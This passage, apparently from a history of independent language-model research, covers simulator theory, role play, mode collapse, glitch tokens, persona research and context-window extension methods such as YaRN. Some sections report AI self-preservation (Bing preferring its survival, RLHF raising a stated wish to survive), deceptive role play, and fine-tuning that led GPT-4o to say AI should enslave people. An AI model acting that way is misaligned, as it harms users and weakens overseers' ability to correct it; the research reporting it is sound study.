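and revise its view of *c* after every token. Suppose a narrator is equally likely to be honest or a liar, and that honest narrators give true answers 95% of the time and liars 10%. The first answer will be true with probability 52.5%. If it is, the chance that the narrator is honest rises to 90%, and the next answer will be true with probability 87%. Nothing about the model has changed, only the evidence about whom it is continuing.

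The account therefore predicts that a base model's apparent ability will vary with the character it is writing. Scott Alexander, on his later blog Astral Codex Ten, retold janus's example of a user who got a dumb answer from GPT-3 and then a smart one after asking how a super-smart AI would reply. The account also predicts that a base model will repeat common mistakes, because it learned what people write, whether or not it is correct. It further predicts that characters will disappear when a scene ends and that the model will write both sides of a quarrel without favouring either.

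Users had noticed most of this before September 2022, and Gwern had already warned them not to conclude from a failed prompt that a model lacked an ability. The essay organised known observations more than it predicted new ones. It gave no numbers, so it is hard to say what result would have counted against it.

### Loom

A single sample from a base model shows only one of many possible continuations. Loom, the program janus used to explore GPT-3, saves multiple continuations in a tree. A user writes an opening, generates several continuations, extends the promising ones and can return to any earlier point. In *Multiversal views on language models* (2021), Reynolds and McDonell described an interface of this kind 19 months before *Simulators*. They called the tree a multiverse, after the interpretation of quantum mechanics in which every possible outcome occurs in some branch.

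They pointed out that branches can differ in how events develop from the same situation, and also in the situation itself, which the text may leave open. If a story hasn't revealed whether a mentor is good or evil, some branches will contain a good mentor and some an evil one.

Such trees quickly become unmanageable, since five continuations at each of four points give 625 endings. Reynolds and McDonell proposed branching only where the model was uncertain. The program takes different tokens until their combined probability passes a threshold. With a threshold of 90%, a token with a probability of 99% produces no branch, while tokens with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 15% and 10% produce four.

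Five people tested the interface and wrote the equivalent of thousands of pages with it. Three reported a creative freedom they had not imagined before. But when generating text was easier than editing it, users tended to become passive and just pick from what GPT-3 offered. The test did not compare the interface with ordinary writing tools, so it shows little more than that some users were enthusiastic.

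The public code, socketteer's *loom*, can also draw a "block multiverse". Each possible token is a block whose height shows the probability of the whole sequence up to and including that token. If a token with a 40% chance follows one with a 50% chance, its block is a fifth of the full height. Clicking a block enlarges it so the user can see what would follow.

### Role play in Nature

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) brought the account into the academic literature, citing janus for the idea of a simulator and its simulacra. Murray Shanahan worked at DeepMind and Imperial College London, and the other two gave EleutherAI as their affiliation. They posted the paper in May 2023, and *Nature* published it that November.

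In "Role play with large language models", Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds wanted a way to describe chatbots in everyday terms such as "believes" and "wants" without implying that a chatbot has a human mind. The simpler of their suggestions was to think of the chatbot as playing a role. They compared it to an improviser rather than an actor with a script, because the model's character is not fixed in advance. A range of characters remains possible, which they called a superposition, and each new line rules some of them out.

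They illustrated this with the game of twenty questions. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks for the answer. The chatbot names an object that fits its earlier replies. If the user regenerates that last response, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits, so it cannot have chosen one at the start.

According to a footnote in the paper, a chatbot could avoid this by recording its choice in hidden text, which reasoning models can now do. Newer models may not need to write the choice down, since Anthropic's J-lens experiments suggest that Claude Sonnet 4.5 can represent an item internally before naming it, at least over a short stretch of text.

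Shanahan and colleagues also used role play to separate three reasons for a false answer. If the model is making something up, regenerating the response will produce many different answers. If its training data was wrong or out of date, it will keep giving the same answer. For example, a model trained before the 2022 World Cup might consistently name France as the champions when asked in 2023. A model playing a deceiver may also be consistent, but its story should change with the listener. A dishonest car dealer would lie about a car's age to a buyer who knows only the mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only the age. A person could expose the deception by playing both buyers.

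This makes the account testable, though the signs are not conclusive, because someone playing an honest adviser would also tell two buyers different things if the buyers asked different questions.

In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a user that it would probably choose its own survival over his. Shanahan and colleagues saw this as the chatbot playing a familiar character from fiction, with no conscious being behind it. They still did not think role play made a model safe, because a chatbot that can send email or move money can harm people just as much when it is only playing a part.

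### Objections to the simulator account

In April 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, published *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. He argued that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists the product of two prime numbers and then the primes. The page's author started with 89 and 97 and multiplied them to get 8,633. A model predicting the page is given 8,633 first and has to factor it, so imitating the author's thoughts would not help. Factoring is a different task from multiplying, and much harder when the numbers are large.

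On LessWrong, critics of *Simulators* used similar examples to argue that the word "simulator" was misleading. A weather simulation calculates each state of the atmosphere from the one before, but GPT-4 is unlikely to answer a geography question by simulating the person who wrote it. Defenders replied that the critics had misread the essay. In their view, the simulation is of the text, and the model supplies the rule for getting from one state of it to the next.

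The defence works, but it weakens the claim, because any program that generates text token by token has such a rule. The rule does not show whether the network represents characters internally, and Shanahan and colleagues expressly took no position on that. The distinction between model and character still holds despite the objection, but the comparison with physics is only an analogy.

Reinforcement learning is a more serious problem for the account. The argument from training depends on the model never being rewarded for the consequences of what it writes. In RLHF, the model is scored on a whole answer, so it can gain by steering the text. janus had listed this among the open questions. Shanahan and colleagues likewise confined their argument to base models, and warned that the distinction between simulator and simulacra might start to break down after such training. They still thought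 role play was a useful description, partly because Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic had found that some RLHF made models express a stronger wish to survive.

### Narrow answers from text-davinci-002

Two months after *Simulators*, janus's essay *Mysteries of mode collapse* described a model that no longer behaved like a simulator. The model was text-davinci-002, a relative of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Conjecture dated the essay 8 November 2022, and its original title ended with "due to RLHF".

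When asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 nearly always replied that the question had no single answer, even at temperature 1. It often gave the next token a probability above 99%. The base model, davinci, gave widely varying replies. janus called this loss of variety "mode collapse", borrowing the term for image generators that produce the same few pictures over and over.

After asking the models for random numbers, janus doubted an obvious explanation, that OpenAI's training examples had included many tactful answers to controversial questions. For an integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42. text-davinci-002 usually favoured one number, most often 97, 33 or 42, with a probability of about 10% to 70% depending on the prompt. When the prompt described the roll of a fair die, it gave the highest number the most probability. Its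 numbers were much more random when the prompt looked like a Python session, and in that format they were more random than davinci's.

Some readers suggested that the model was merely behaving as if someone had lowered its temperature. janus tried raising it, but the answers barely changed at 1.4 and soon became incoherent at 1.9. This is because a high temperature can shift most of the probability to unlikely tokens. If one token has a probability of 99% and a thousand others share the remaining 1% equally, then at a temperature of 1.9 the first token falls to 30% and the others get 70% between them. If only a few of those others make sense, the model goes from repeating itself to writing nonsense, with no useful setting in between.

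janus also edited the answers partway through. In one test, the inserted sentence had people believing in bugs because they mistook shadows for substance. The model accommodated this and then finished with exactly the same last sentence as before. janus called such endings attractors. Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, supplied an extreme example. Researchers there had trained a model too hard to write positive text, and its stories kept ending in wedding parties. At least once it ended the story it was given and started a new one about a wedding.

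The wedding parties illustrate the objection from reinforcement learning. A base model is not trained to favor a particular ending, but this model had been rewarded for reaching one.

### The correction

On 19 November janus published *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. Several credible sources had said that OpenAI had not used RLHF for text-davinci-002. For several months janus had attributed the model's oddities to RLHF in discussions with dozens of people, and nobody had objected. janus apologised for spreading the mistake, left the observations in place and changed the title. A side note on OpenAI's website had mentioned a "similar but slightly different" training method.

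OpenAI then settled the matter by publishing an index of its models, which showed that it had fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on demonstrations written by people and on model outputs that raters had scored 7 out of 7. The next version, text-davinci-003, was the one trained with RLHF, as Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* explains.

RLHF might still have contributed indirectly. Jan Leike of OpenAI said that the top-rated outputs came from a mixture of earlier models, with few if any from base models. If some of those models had been trained with RLHF, text-davinci-002 might have learned its narrowness from their outputs. Leike did not say how the earlier models had been trained, so outsiders could not check.

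In March 2023 another researcher at Conjecture compared the models in *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*.

| Model | Training after next-token prediction | Random integer from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| davinci | None | Fairly even, slightly favours 42 |
| text-davinci-002 | Fine-tuning on demonstrations and top-rated outputs | Strongly favours 97 |
| text-davinci-003 | RLHF | Does not collapse to 97 |

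Two further prompts, which imitated computer terminals, produced no clear pattern. The base model also reproduced one of janus's stranger examples. janus had asked for a story told by a lawyer hired to represent LaMDA, a Google chatbot, and the lawyer kept leaving almost at once. With davinci, someone left in six of the first ten attempts. But the researcher had used a temperature of 0.3, which makes any model's outputs more alike.

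RLHF usually includes a penalty that should limit the narrowing. It adjusts the model's probabilities q to maximise

average reward − β × KL(q‖p),

where p is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible solution makes q(y) proportional to p(y) × exp(r(y)/β), where r(y) is the reward for answer y. Take two answers that were equally likely at first, and suppose that one earns a reward higher by 1. With β at 1, the better answer ends up with 73% of the probability. With β at 0.2, it gets 99.3%. The penalty can therefore prevent mode collapse or barely slow it down, depending on a setting that outsiders could not see.

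A commenter objected that the comparison measured the wrong thing, because every story could end at a wedding even if the model had many options for each word along the way. The commenter had also found it much harder to get unrhymed poetry from text-davinci-003 than from text-davinci-002. The researcher agreed that the effect was hard to measure and had tried comparing whole answers without success.

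Later in 2023, Robert Kirk and colleagues ran a better-controlled study, training the models themselves so that they knew exactly how each had been trained. They found that RLHF reduced the variety of outputs considerably more than supervised fine-tuning did. Gwern's *Generative AI mode collapse* now treats the loss of variety as a general side effect of training on preferences. janus was therefore wrong about the cause in text-davinci-002 but right that RLHF tends to make a model's outputs less varied, as results from the overtrained OpenAI models had already suggested.

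### Glitch tokens

Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found a different kind of odd behaviour in January 2023, while at the SERI-MATS programme. They had been grouping the 50,257 tokens of GPT-2 and GPT-J by their embeddings, the vectors a model looks up for the tokens it reads. They used k-means, an algorithm that assigns each vector to the nearest of several centre points, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats.

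Most of the groups made sense, but a few peculiar tokens kept turning up near the centres. *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023) reports that these were also among the tokens closest to the average of the whole vocabulary. They included " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and " attRot", each with a leading space.

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, asked GPT-3 models to repeat certain tokens. A model might reply to " SolidGoldMagikarp" with "distribute", and to " StreamerBot" with "You're a jerk." Some replies were evasive and others were threats or jokes. Many of the tokens also made the answers vary at temperature 0, where the program always takes the most probable token and should give the same answer every time. When the leading tokens were almost tied, tiny rounding differences between runs may have changed which one was chosen.

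LessWrong's *Glitch Tokens* dates the first post to 5 February 2023. Three days earlier, someone on Twitter had named SolidGoldMagikarp as a favourite token, credited a user called nabla_theta, and suggested asking GPT-3 to repeat it. *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023) also describes using such tokens to identify models, since text-davinci-003 reliably output "distribute" and text-davinci-002 "disperse". Rumbelow and Watkins cannot claim to have been the first to notice the token, but they contributed a way of finding many more and a record of what they did.

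SolidGoldMagikarp and TheNitromeFan were Reddit users who posted in a forum where people count upwards, one number per post. Their usernames appeared there so often that byte-pair encoding, which merges adjacent pieces of text that frequently occur together, gave each name its own token. If OpenAI then trained its models on text with few or no such pages, the tokens would hardly ever have appeared in training.

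Byte-pair encoding can also create unused tokens even when the two sets of text are the same. It builds long tokens from shorter ones and keeps the shorter ones in the vocabulary. For example, "GoldMagikarp" became a token as a step toward " SolidGoldMagikarp", and it almost never appears once the longer token exists.

Lack of training affects both reading and writing. On the input side, the embedding stays close to its random starting point, so it tells the model almost nothing about which token it has received. On the output side, the effect of training on the logit of token *j* depends on

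∂loss/∂zⱼ = pⱼ − yⱼ,

where pⱼ is the probability the model gave the token, and yⱼ is 1 if it was the right answer and 0 if not. For a token that is never right, yⱼ is always 0, so every step pushes its logit down. The model can neither recognise the token nor easily produce it, and asking for a repetition requires both.

This explains why the model fails, but not why it responds with an insult. Watkins then studied the replies and found that " petertodd" tended to produce dark, villainous themes. These could come from faint traces in the training data or from the prompt, which gives the model something nameless and asks it to continue. It's difficult to tell which when the model's training text is secret.

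OpenAI had apparently fixed the problem in ChatGPT by 14 February, nine days after the first post, although other models on its website still behaved strangely.

Sander Land and Max Bartolo, at the AI company Cohere, turned the search into a standard procedure in *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), which cited Rumbelow and Watkins and tested a wide range of models. They first checked the tokeniser for entries that ordinary text could never produce. They then looked in the weights for signs that a token had received little training, such as an unusually short input vector, or an output vector resembling those of tokens known to be unused, since training pushes the output vectors of all unused tokens in much the same direction. Finally, they asked each model to repeat its most suspicious tokens and counted those to which it gave almost no probability.

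They found such tokens in nearly every model they examined, typically between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary. The under-training explanation is the best supported idea in this area because anyone can check its prediction about the weights, and the prediction held for models that Rumbelow and Watkins had not examined.

### nostalgebraist on the assistant

In June 2025 nostalgebraist published *the void*, a long essay on the character that people meet when they talk to a chatbot. He started from the same view of base models as janus, that to continue a text, a model has to infer what kind of person would have written it. He then asked who was supposed to be writing the assistant's lines.

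nostalgebraist traced the assistant character to a 2021 paper by Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic. They had a base model act as an assistant by giving it invented conversations between people and a helpful, honest and harmless AI. No such AI existed yet, so the model's training text contained no real examples to imitate. nostalgebraist also thought the description was thin, because a real person who is helpful has reasons for being so, as well as interests and a history. The conversations showed what the assistant would say but left its inner life blank, which is the void his title refers to.

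ChatGPT turned the AI assistant from an imagined character into a real one in late 2022, and the web soon filled with its answers and with articles about it. Models trained later could learn from this text what an AI assistant is like. nostalgebraist worried that they would also learn from the predictions of AI safety researchers, who had written for years about machines that deceive their makers. He was especially critical of tests in which researchers put a model in a melodramatic story and then reported that it had behaved like a villain, because he thought they had written that role for it.

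The essay is an interpretation and contains no experiments. It is most convincing about the 2021 prompt. By 2025, Anthropic had been training Claude for more than a year to have particular traits, such as curiosity, so the character was less empty than he suggested. His remark about tests also has a limit. As Shanahan and colleagues had already pointed out, a model that plays the villain whenever a situation resembles a thriller is still dangerous if the situation is real.

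In early 2026, Cameron Tice and colleagues tested nostalgebraist's worry about training text. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on text containing different amounts of writing about AI. Adding documents about badly behaved AIs made the models choose bad actions more often, while adding documents about well-behaved ones cut the rate of bad actions from 45% to 9%. Later training to act as an assistant weakened the effect but did not remove it. The results support his claim that models learn expectations about AI from their training text, though the researchers used synthetic documents in larger amounts than that text would normally include.

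### Personas in the labs' work of 2026

In February 2026, Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah of Anthropic described what they called the persona selection model. According to this account, a model learns to simulate many characters as it learns to predict text, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. They did not present the idea as new, and cited janus and nostalgebraist among those who had proposed versions of it.

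Some of the best evidence for this account came from an experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the answer contained a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't told about. The model then began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as that AI should enslave people. This hardly happened when the user in the training examples asked for flawed code for a security class, even though the code was the same. If training had only taught the model to write bad code, the two versions should have had the same effect. The difference makes sense if training also works as evidence about character, as in the example of the honest and lying narrators, because secretly planting a flaw suggests malice in a way that helping a teacher doesn't.

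In January 2026, Christina Lu and colleagues, working with Anthropic, looked for characters in the internal activity of three open models. They recorded this activity while the models played 275 roles, and found that the roles differed mainly in how closely they resembled the usual assistant. Shifting the activity away from the assistant along this direction made a model more likely to claim another identity. Base models had a similar direction, associated with helpful human roles such as consultants and coaches. The study goes further than *Simulators*, which described only the text. It also suggests that the assistant was never entirely a void, because it was formed partly from people described in the models' training text.

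Anthropic has also deliberately tried to define Claude's character. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. This reduced the models' own misconduct almost to zero in a test built on fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is quite different from being tempted. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, which explains how Anthropic wants Claude to act and why. Training on situations resembling the test improved test scores but not the results of separate audits.

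This is roughly what the persona account predicts. Reasons and stories indicate what kind of character the model is playing, while a list of correct responses may teach it only those responses. But the results would also fit a simpler explanation, that models generalise better from varied training examples than from narrow ones.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah left open how much of a model's behaviour the assistant character explains, and whether their account will still hold as labs use more reinforcement learning.

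## How results were shared, credited and taken up

Most independent work on language models was published without journal review, including the essays Anthropic's researchers cited when they credited janus and nostalgebraist with versions of the persona idea. A result might start as a chat message or a tweet, become a forum post with a notebook of code, and receive corrections in the comments. Some authors later turned their posts into preprints, and labs followed up on a few of them.

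### Chat, forum posts and notebooks

The main advantage of these channels was speed. For example, OpenAI appeared to fix the glitch tokens less than two weeks after the first tweet about them.

EleutherAI's volunteers built on image generators even faster. On 19 July 2021 OpenAI released models that generated pictures of the objects in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. EleutherAI recalls that OpenAI published them only because it thought they couldn't generate anything else. Six days after the release, a programmer called RiversHaveWings combined them with CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a caption, to generate pictures from written descriptions.

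Sharing a result as a notebook that anyone could run let other people build on it without waiting for a paper. In spring 2021 EleutherAI's volunteers developed VQGAN-CLIP, an image generator, and shared it as a Colab notebook, which users improved in many versions of their own. The developers took about a year to write the paper, and joked that people had used the program a billion times by then. Unlike a paper, though, a notebook can stop working when the software libraries it depends on change.

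Forums were good for open correction, because an objection stayed on the same page as the claim. Gurkenglas corrected nostalgebraist's interpretation of the logit lens in this way. But nobody was obliged to check a post, and janus's mistake about RLHF went unchallenged for months. Corrections also reached fewer people than the original claims, as EleutherAI found after publishing scores for GPT-NeoX that were too low.

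Informal work was also hard to find and cite. Discord has its own search, but web search engines do not show what people write there. A LessWrong post, *citability of lesswrong and the alignment forum*, complained that academics had no easy way to cite posts from either site. Gwern had added hidden tags to his website for Google Scholar and merged duplicate records of his essays by hand.

Posting a preprint solved most of these problems, but forum authors could not always post one. arXiv, where most machine-learning researchers post their papers, rejected the forum post in which Nanda first explained how a small network does modular addition. A leading conference later accepted the formal paper.

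Nobody seems to have published a count of how often papers cite forum posts. A count would understate the posts' influence, because authors often cite a later paper instead of the post it grew out of. Credit also varies widely from case to case. For example, Reynolds and McDonell cited the AI Dungeon players, but Google's researchers did not.

### EleutherAI's research in public

Phang and colleagues subtitled their 2022 paper on EleutherAI "Going Beyond 'Open Science' to 'Science in the Open'". Open science usually means that anyone can read the finished paper and use the data and code. EleutherAI also let anyone watch and join the research as it happened.

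A project usually began when someone on the Discord server read a new paper or noticed an unanswered question in existing work. That person often ran the first experiments alone, then recruited volunteers once other people became interested. When the plan was clear enough, the group could ask for time on EleutherAI's shared processors and might get its own channel. Other members read these channels to keep up with the work, and sometimes helped with a bug. Only a few channels, for administration and moderation, were private.

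Phang and colleagues gave several reasons for holding discussions in public by default. Newcomers could read a project's whole history and start contributing without asking anyone to explain it. Researchers elsewhere who had met the same problems would join in to offer advice. Almost everything happened in writing instead of on calls, so people on opposite sides of the world could work together. Phang and colleagues also thought the joking tone of a chat service built for gamers made people more willing to share half-tested guesses and negative results, which published papers often leave out.

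Other open groups were more private. BigScience, the collaboration that trained the multilingual model BLOOM, worked in an invitation-only Slack workspace. LAION, which publishes large image datasets, had a public Discord server but did much of its research on a second, private one.

The evidence that working in public made EleutherAI successful is weak. The paper is five members' account of their own group, and it includes no measurements or comparison with similar projects run in private. EleutherAI also had donated hardware and the obvious goal of copying GPT-3, and either could have attracted volunteers.

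The paper is more convincing about the drawbacks, because its authors had no reason to exaggerate them. Volunteers lost interest, delivered work late or never finished it. For example, Igor Ostrovsky, nostalgebraist and Stella Biderman developed the tuned lens in early 2022, but Ostrovsky started a company and the others were busy, so it lay unfinished until Nora Belrose took it over.

Anyone could take an idea from EleutherAI's server and publish it without credit, and a lab or well-funded university group could finish an experiment sooner than volunteers could. Members tried to protect their claims to ideas by writing up smaller findings on the EleutherAI blog and by citing their own tweets, including a 2021 tweet by Biderman about rotary embeddings. Phang and colleagues admitted that this didn't always work, but thought the benefits of openness outweighed the risk. They didn't describe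 a specific case, so it is unclear how often ideas were stolen.

EleutherAI couldn't screen its public discussions for harmful information, because messages were visible as soon as they were posted. Its members thought carefully before releasing a major model, but in discussions they had to rely on one another's judgement. When Connor Leahy left to found Conjecture, one attraction of having employees, according to EleutherAI, was that he could forbid them to share "infohazards", information that could do harm if it spread.

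### Longer context windows

A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. In the summer of 2023, hobbyists and Meta worked out how to extend it using little compute, and several labs later used the hobbyists' methods.

Meta had trained its first LLaMA models on passages of 2,048 tokens. On longer text, the perplexity of the 7-billion-parameter model rose from about 7 to over 1,000. The rotary embeddings caused this rise. They encode a token's position by rotating pairs of entries at different speeds, and the slowest pair in LLaMA turns by only 0.0066° per token. The angle of that pair differs by 13° between tokens 2,000 places apart and by 53° between tokens 8,000 places apart, a difference that did not occur in training.

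In June 2023 a hobbyist called kaiokendev found a simple way to lengthen the context window while training SuperHOT, an add-on that adapted LLaMA for adult content. To make the window four times as long, the program divides every position by four before calculating the rotation. The 8,000th token then gets the rotation that the 2,000th used to have, and the next token is treated as number 2,000.25. Two tokens 8,000 places apart now differ by 13°, as tokens 2,000 places apart did before. Fractional positions work because a vector can be rotated by any angle.

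kaiokendev had tested this only lightly. The model page, *SuperHOT Prototype 2 w/ 4-8K Context*, reports training on passages of about 4,000 tokens and good results up to about 6,000. kaiokendev simply assumed that the model would also work at 8,000.

Four researchers at Meta were already preparing a paper on the same idea, which they called position interpolation. In *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023) tested it on models with up to 65 billion weights and windows of up to 32,768 tokens. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, the smallest LLaMA had a perplexity of 6.95 on books with a window of 8,192 tokens. Fine-tuning the model on long passages without rescaling the positions took 10,000 steps and gave a worse perplexity of 7.69. The researchers also proved a limit on how erratic the attention scores can become with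 rescaling, about 600 times tighter than the known bound for unscaled positions.

Just before releasing the paper, Chen and colleagues learned of kaiokendev's post and added a paragraph describing it as concurrent work. Kaiokendev published first, but that doesn't establish who had the idea first. Meta's experiments used up to 128 graphics processors and could hardly have been done in the few days after the post.

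### From a Reddit post to YaRN

A few days after Meta's paper, someone called bloc97 pointed out a weakness of the method on Reddit. Dividing every position by four also slows the fastest pair, from 57° per token to 14°, and the model needs this pair to tell neighbouring tokens apart. bloc97 suggested leaving the positions alone and changing the constant 10,000 that sets the speeds. For a window *s* times as long, the new constant is

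10,000 × s^(d/(d−2)),

where d is the number of entries rotated, 128 in LLaMA. For *s* = 4 it comes to about 40,890. The fastest pair then keeps its speed, the slowest turns at exactly a quarter of its old speed, and the others fall in between. The change took three lines of code, and bloc97 had worked out the formula over lunch. It let LLaMA read 4,096 tokens with little loss of quality and no fine-tuning at all. bloc97 couldn't afford to fine-tune a model but expected this to improve the results further.

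Contrary to that expectation, models with the new constant did worse than models with position interpolation after fine-tuning on long text. The formula doesn't slow some of the slow pairs enough. For example, one pair that needs to turn four times as slowly turns only about 3.4 times as slowly, so at long distances it still reaches angles that the model never saw in training.

bloc97 posted a correction as a proposed code change on GitHub. It treats each pair according to r, the number of full turns the pair makes within the original window. If r is above 32, the speed θ stays the same. If r is below 1, the speed is divided by *s*. In between, the new speed is a mixture,

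(1 − γ) θ/s + γθ, with γ = (r − 1)/31.

For a LLaMA window extended from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, the methods give these speeds in degrees per token:

| Pair of entries | Original | Position interpolation | bloc97's new constant | bloc97's correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 57.3 | 14.3 | 57.3 | 57.3 |
| Middle | 0.573 | 0.143 | 0.283 | 0.175 |
| Slowest | 0.0066 | 0.0017 | 0.0017 | 0.0017 |

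Another Reddit user, emozilla, proposed calculating *s* from the current length of the text, so that a model would behave normally until the text exceeded the model's original context window.

Programmers started adding these methods to their software before any paper described them. In *llama* (2023), cebtenzzre was adding bloc97's correction to llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers. On 31 August cebtenzzre noted in the same thread that the paper had come out, and a few days later renamed the proposal after the paper. bloc97 also joined the discussion.

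Bowen Peng, Jeffrey Quesnelle and colleagues published the paper *YaRN* in 2023. Peng and Quesnelle, who gave "bloc" and "emozilla" as their email names, worked at Nous Research, an open-source AI group. One co-author was at EleutherAI and the University of Geneva, and another listed no affiliation. Quesnelle had previously released a long-context model with kaiokendev.

YaRN uses bloc97's correction and also multiplies the attention scores by (0.1 ln *s* + 1)², or about 1.30 when *s* is 4. This concentrates attention on the highest-scoring tokens. Peng and colleagues chose this formula because it gave the lowest perplexity on LLaMA models of several sizes. Extending the smallest LLaMA to 32,000 tokens took 128 hours of graphics-processor time, while Meta had used 640 hours to reach 16,000.

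Peng and colleagues concluded that YaRN had "no downsides" compared with position interpolation. This is fair as a comparison between the two methods, but in their results, extending the window with either one lowered the smallest LLaMA's score on MMLU's exam questions. The score fell from 35.7% to 30.0% with YaRN and to 25.9%, about the same as guessing, with position interpolation. bloc97's correction without the change to attention did better than either, at 32.7%.

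ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted *YaRN* for 2024, but the arXiv version of the paper has an error in one formula, which multiplies positions by *s* instead of dividing them. The appendix has the correct formula, as does a later EleutherAI blog post that explains the whole series of methods and links to the original Reddit and GitHub posts.

### Use and credit in later models

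Labs soon used all of these methods. Peng and colleagues noted that Alibaba's first Qwen model used emozilla's idea, and that Meta's Code Llama had raised the constant from 10,000 to 1,000,000. Code Llama's change is similar in kind to bloc97's, but this alone does not show that Meta got the idea from Reddit. Code Llama also shows that cebtenzzre overstated the problem in writing that models with bloc97's first method did not converge when fine-tuned.

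The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) provides the best evidence of YaRN's direct use. DeepSeek extended V3's context window in two stages of 1,000 training steps each. It cited the YaRN paper, used its attention formula and kept the thresholds of 1 and 32 turns that Peng and colleagues had recommended for LLaMA. A survey, *Thus Spake Long-Context Large Language Model* (2025), also lists YaRN for DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) credits YaRN for the long context of those open-weight models.

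Developers were still choosing between the methods in 2026. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using YaRN only in the layers that attend to the whole text, and reports that Google had limited position interpolation to the same kind of layers in Gemma 3. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) reports much worse results on long text when the old constant was kept without YaRN. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes raising the constant in steps while training on longer and longer passages.

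| Model | Year | Longest window, in tokens | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama | 2023 | about 100,000 | Larger constant |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 128,000 | YaRN |
| gpt-oss | 2025 | 131,072 | YaRN |
| Mellum 2 | 2026 | 131,072 | YaRN in some layers |
| Instella-MoE | 2026 | 64,000 | Larger constant and YaRN |
| ZAYA1-8B | 2026 | 131,000 | Larger constant |

These models all come from developers who published the details. Labs seldom explain how their closed models handle long text, so outsiders can't tell whether those use YaRN too.

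Writing a paper made it much easier for bloc97 and emozilla to get credit. Labs that use YaRN can cite Peng and colleagues like any other academic source, but citations of the earlier posts are less reliable. *Extending LLMs’ Context Window with 100 Samples* (2024) credits position interpolation to both kaiokendev and Meta. *LongRoPE2* (2025) credits bloc97's first method to "LocalLLaMA", the Reddit forum where bloc97 posted it.

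A longer context window does not guarantee that a model can reason about everything in it. Mehta, Yin and Durrett (2026), in *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning*, tested models on questions that required combining three facts scattered through a long text. On texts of 16,000 to 128,000 tokens, a small Qwen model got 20.7% right, and switching on YaRN without further training raised this only to 21.2%. Fine-tuning on shorter texts with YaRN raised the score to 81.3%, but ordinary fine-tuning reached 83.6% and fell behind only at the longest length. The researchers reached 90.3% by fine-tuning with YaRN and giving the tokens in the short training texts random positions from a much longer range, which exposed the model to large distances between tokens.

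### Jobs, grants and training programmes

Paid work changed EleutherAI more than the theft of ideas did. After it released GPT-NeoX in February 2022, so many of its leaders left that the remaining members sometimes wondered whether the group was over. EleutherAI described a vicious circle in which people went where the activity was, which made the server less active.

Ben Wang, who wrote the code for GPT-J, and Leo Gao, lead author on the Pile paper, joined OpenAI. Leahy and Sid Black founded Conjecture because Leahy had learned that he could not rely on volunteers for boring work. Louis Castricato started CarperAI to make free software for RLHF. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, hired most of the EleutherAI members with experience in image generation. Biderman also had offers from companies but stayed. She had concluded that EleutherAI was teaching people skills worth hundreds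 of thousands of dollars a year and then asking them to work for nothing.

EleutherAI counted 28 papers by its members in the 18 months to early 2023, a period when members described its server as quiet. The two are consistent because the count includes papers led by other groups, such as BigScience.

Some of the people who left EleutherAI kept publishing. Conjecture grew from eight people to 18 within its first year, and its staff produced an early report on sparse autoencoders and janus's *Simulators*. CarperAI released two software libraries. Gao still took part in EleutherAI's discussions of AI safety. But research on image generation gradually moved off the server, and EleutherAI was left with too few safety researchers to do much beyond interpretability. Others joined EleutherAI. Hailey Schoelkopf, for example, met its members through BigScience and later helped build the Pythia models.

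Biderman revived the group by starting new projects on the server and helping contributors find funding to work part-time. When EleutherAI became a non-profit in early 2023, more than twenty regular contributors were working full-time on research. The Decoder's article *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization* lists funders including Stability AI, Hugging Face, CoreWeave, the cloud company Lambda, the design company Canva and Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub. Stability AI had earlier hired away many of EleutherAI's image researchers. Several of these companies stood to gain from more open models because they hosted models or rented out the processors to run them.

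Grants and training programmes also let people do this work without joining a lab. Grants paid for part of the independent work on sparse autoencoders. SERI-MATS, later called MATS, held its first British session in 2022. It gave participants, who later included Rumbelow and Watkins, the mentors and colleagues that people working alone had to find on forums and chat servers. These examples don't show how many participants stayed independent afterwards, or how many would have done similar research without the support.

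## How the methods compared with those of the labs

Grants and training programmes gave independent researchers time and colleagues, but the labs still had far more computing power, as well as models and training data that nobody else could inspect. On a few occasions, independent researchers and a lab tested nearly the same idea, which makes their methods easier to compare.

| Idea | Outsiders' test | Lab's test |
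|---|---|---|
| Written steps | Single dialogues, shared as posts and screenshots (July 2020) | 1,319 school maths problems, among other tests (January 2022) |
| Longer context windows | Light testing, with good results up to about 6,000 tokens (June 2023) | Models with up to 65 billion weights and windows of up to 32,768 tokens (June 2023) |
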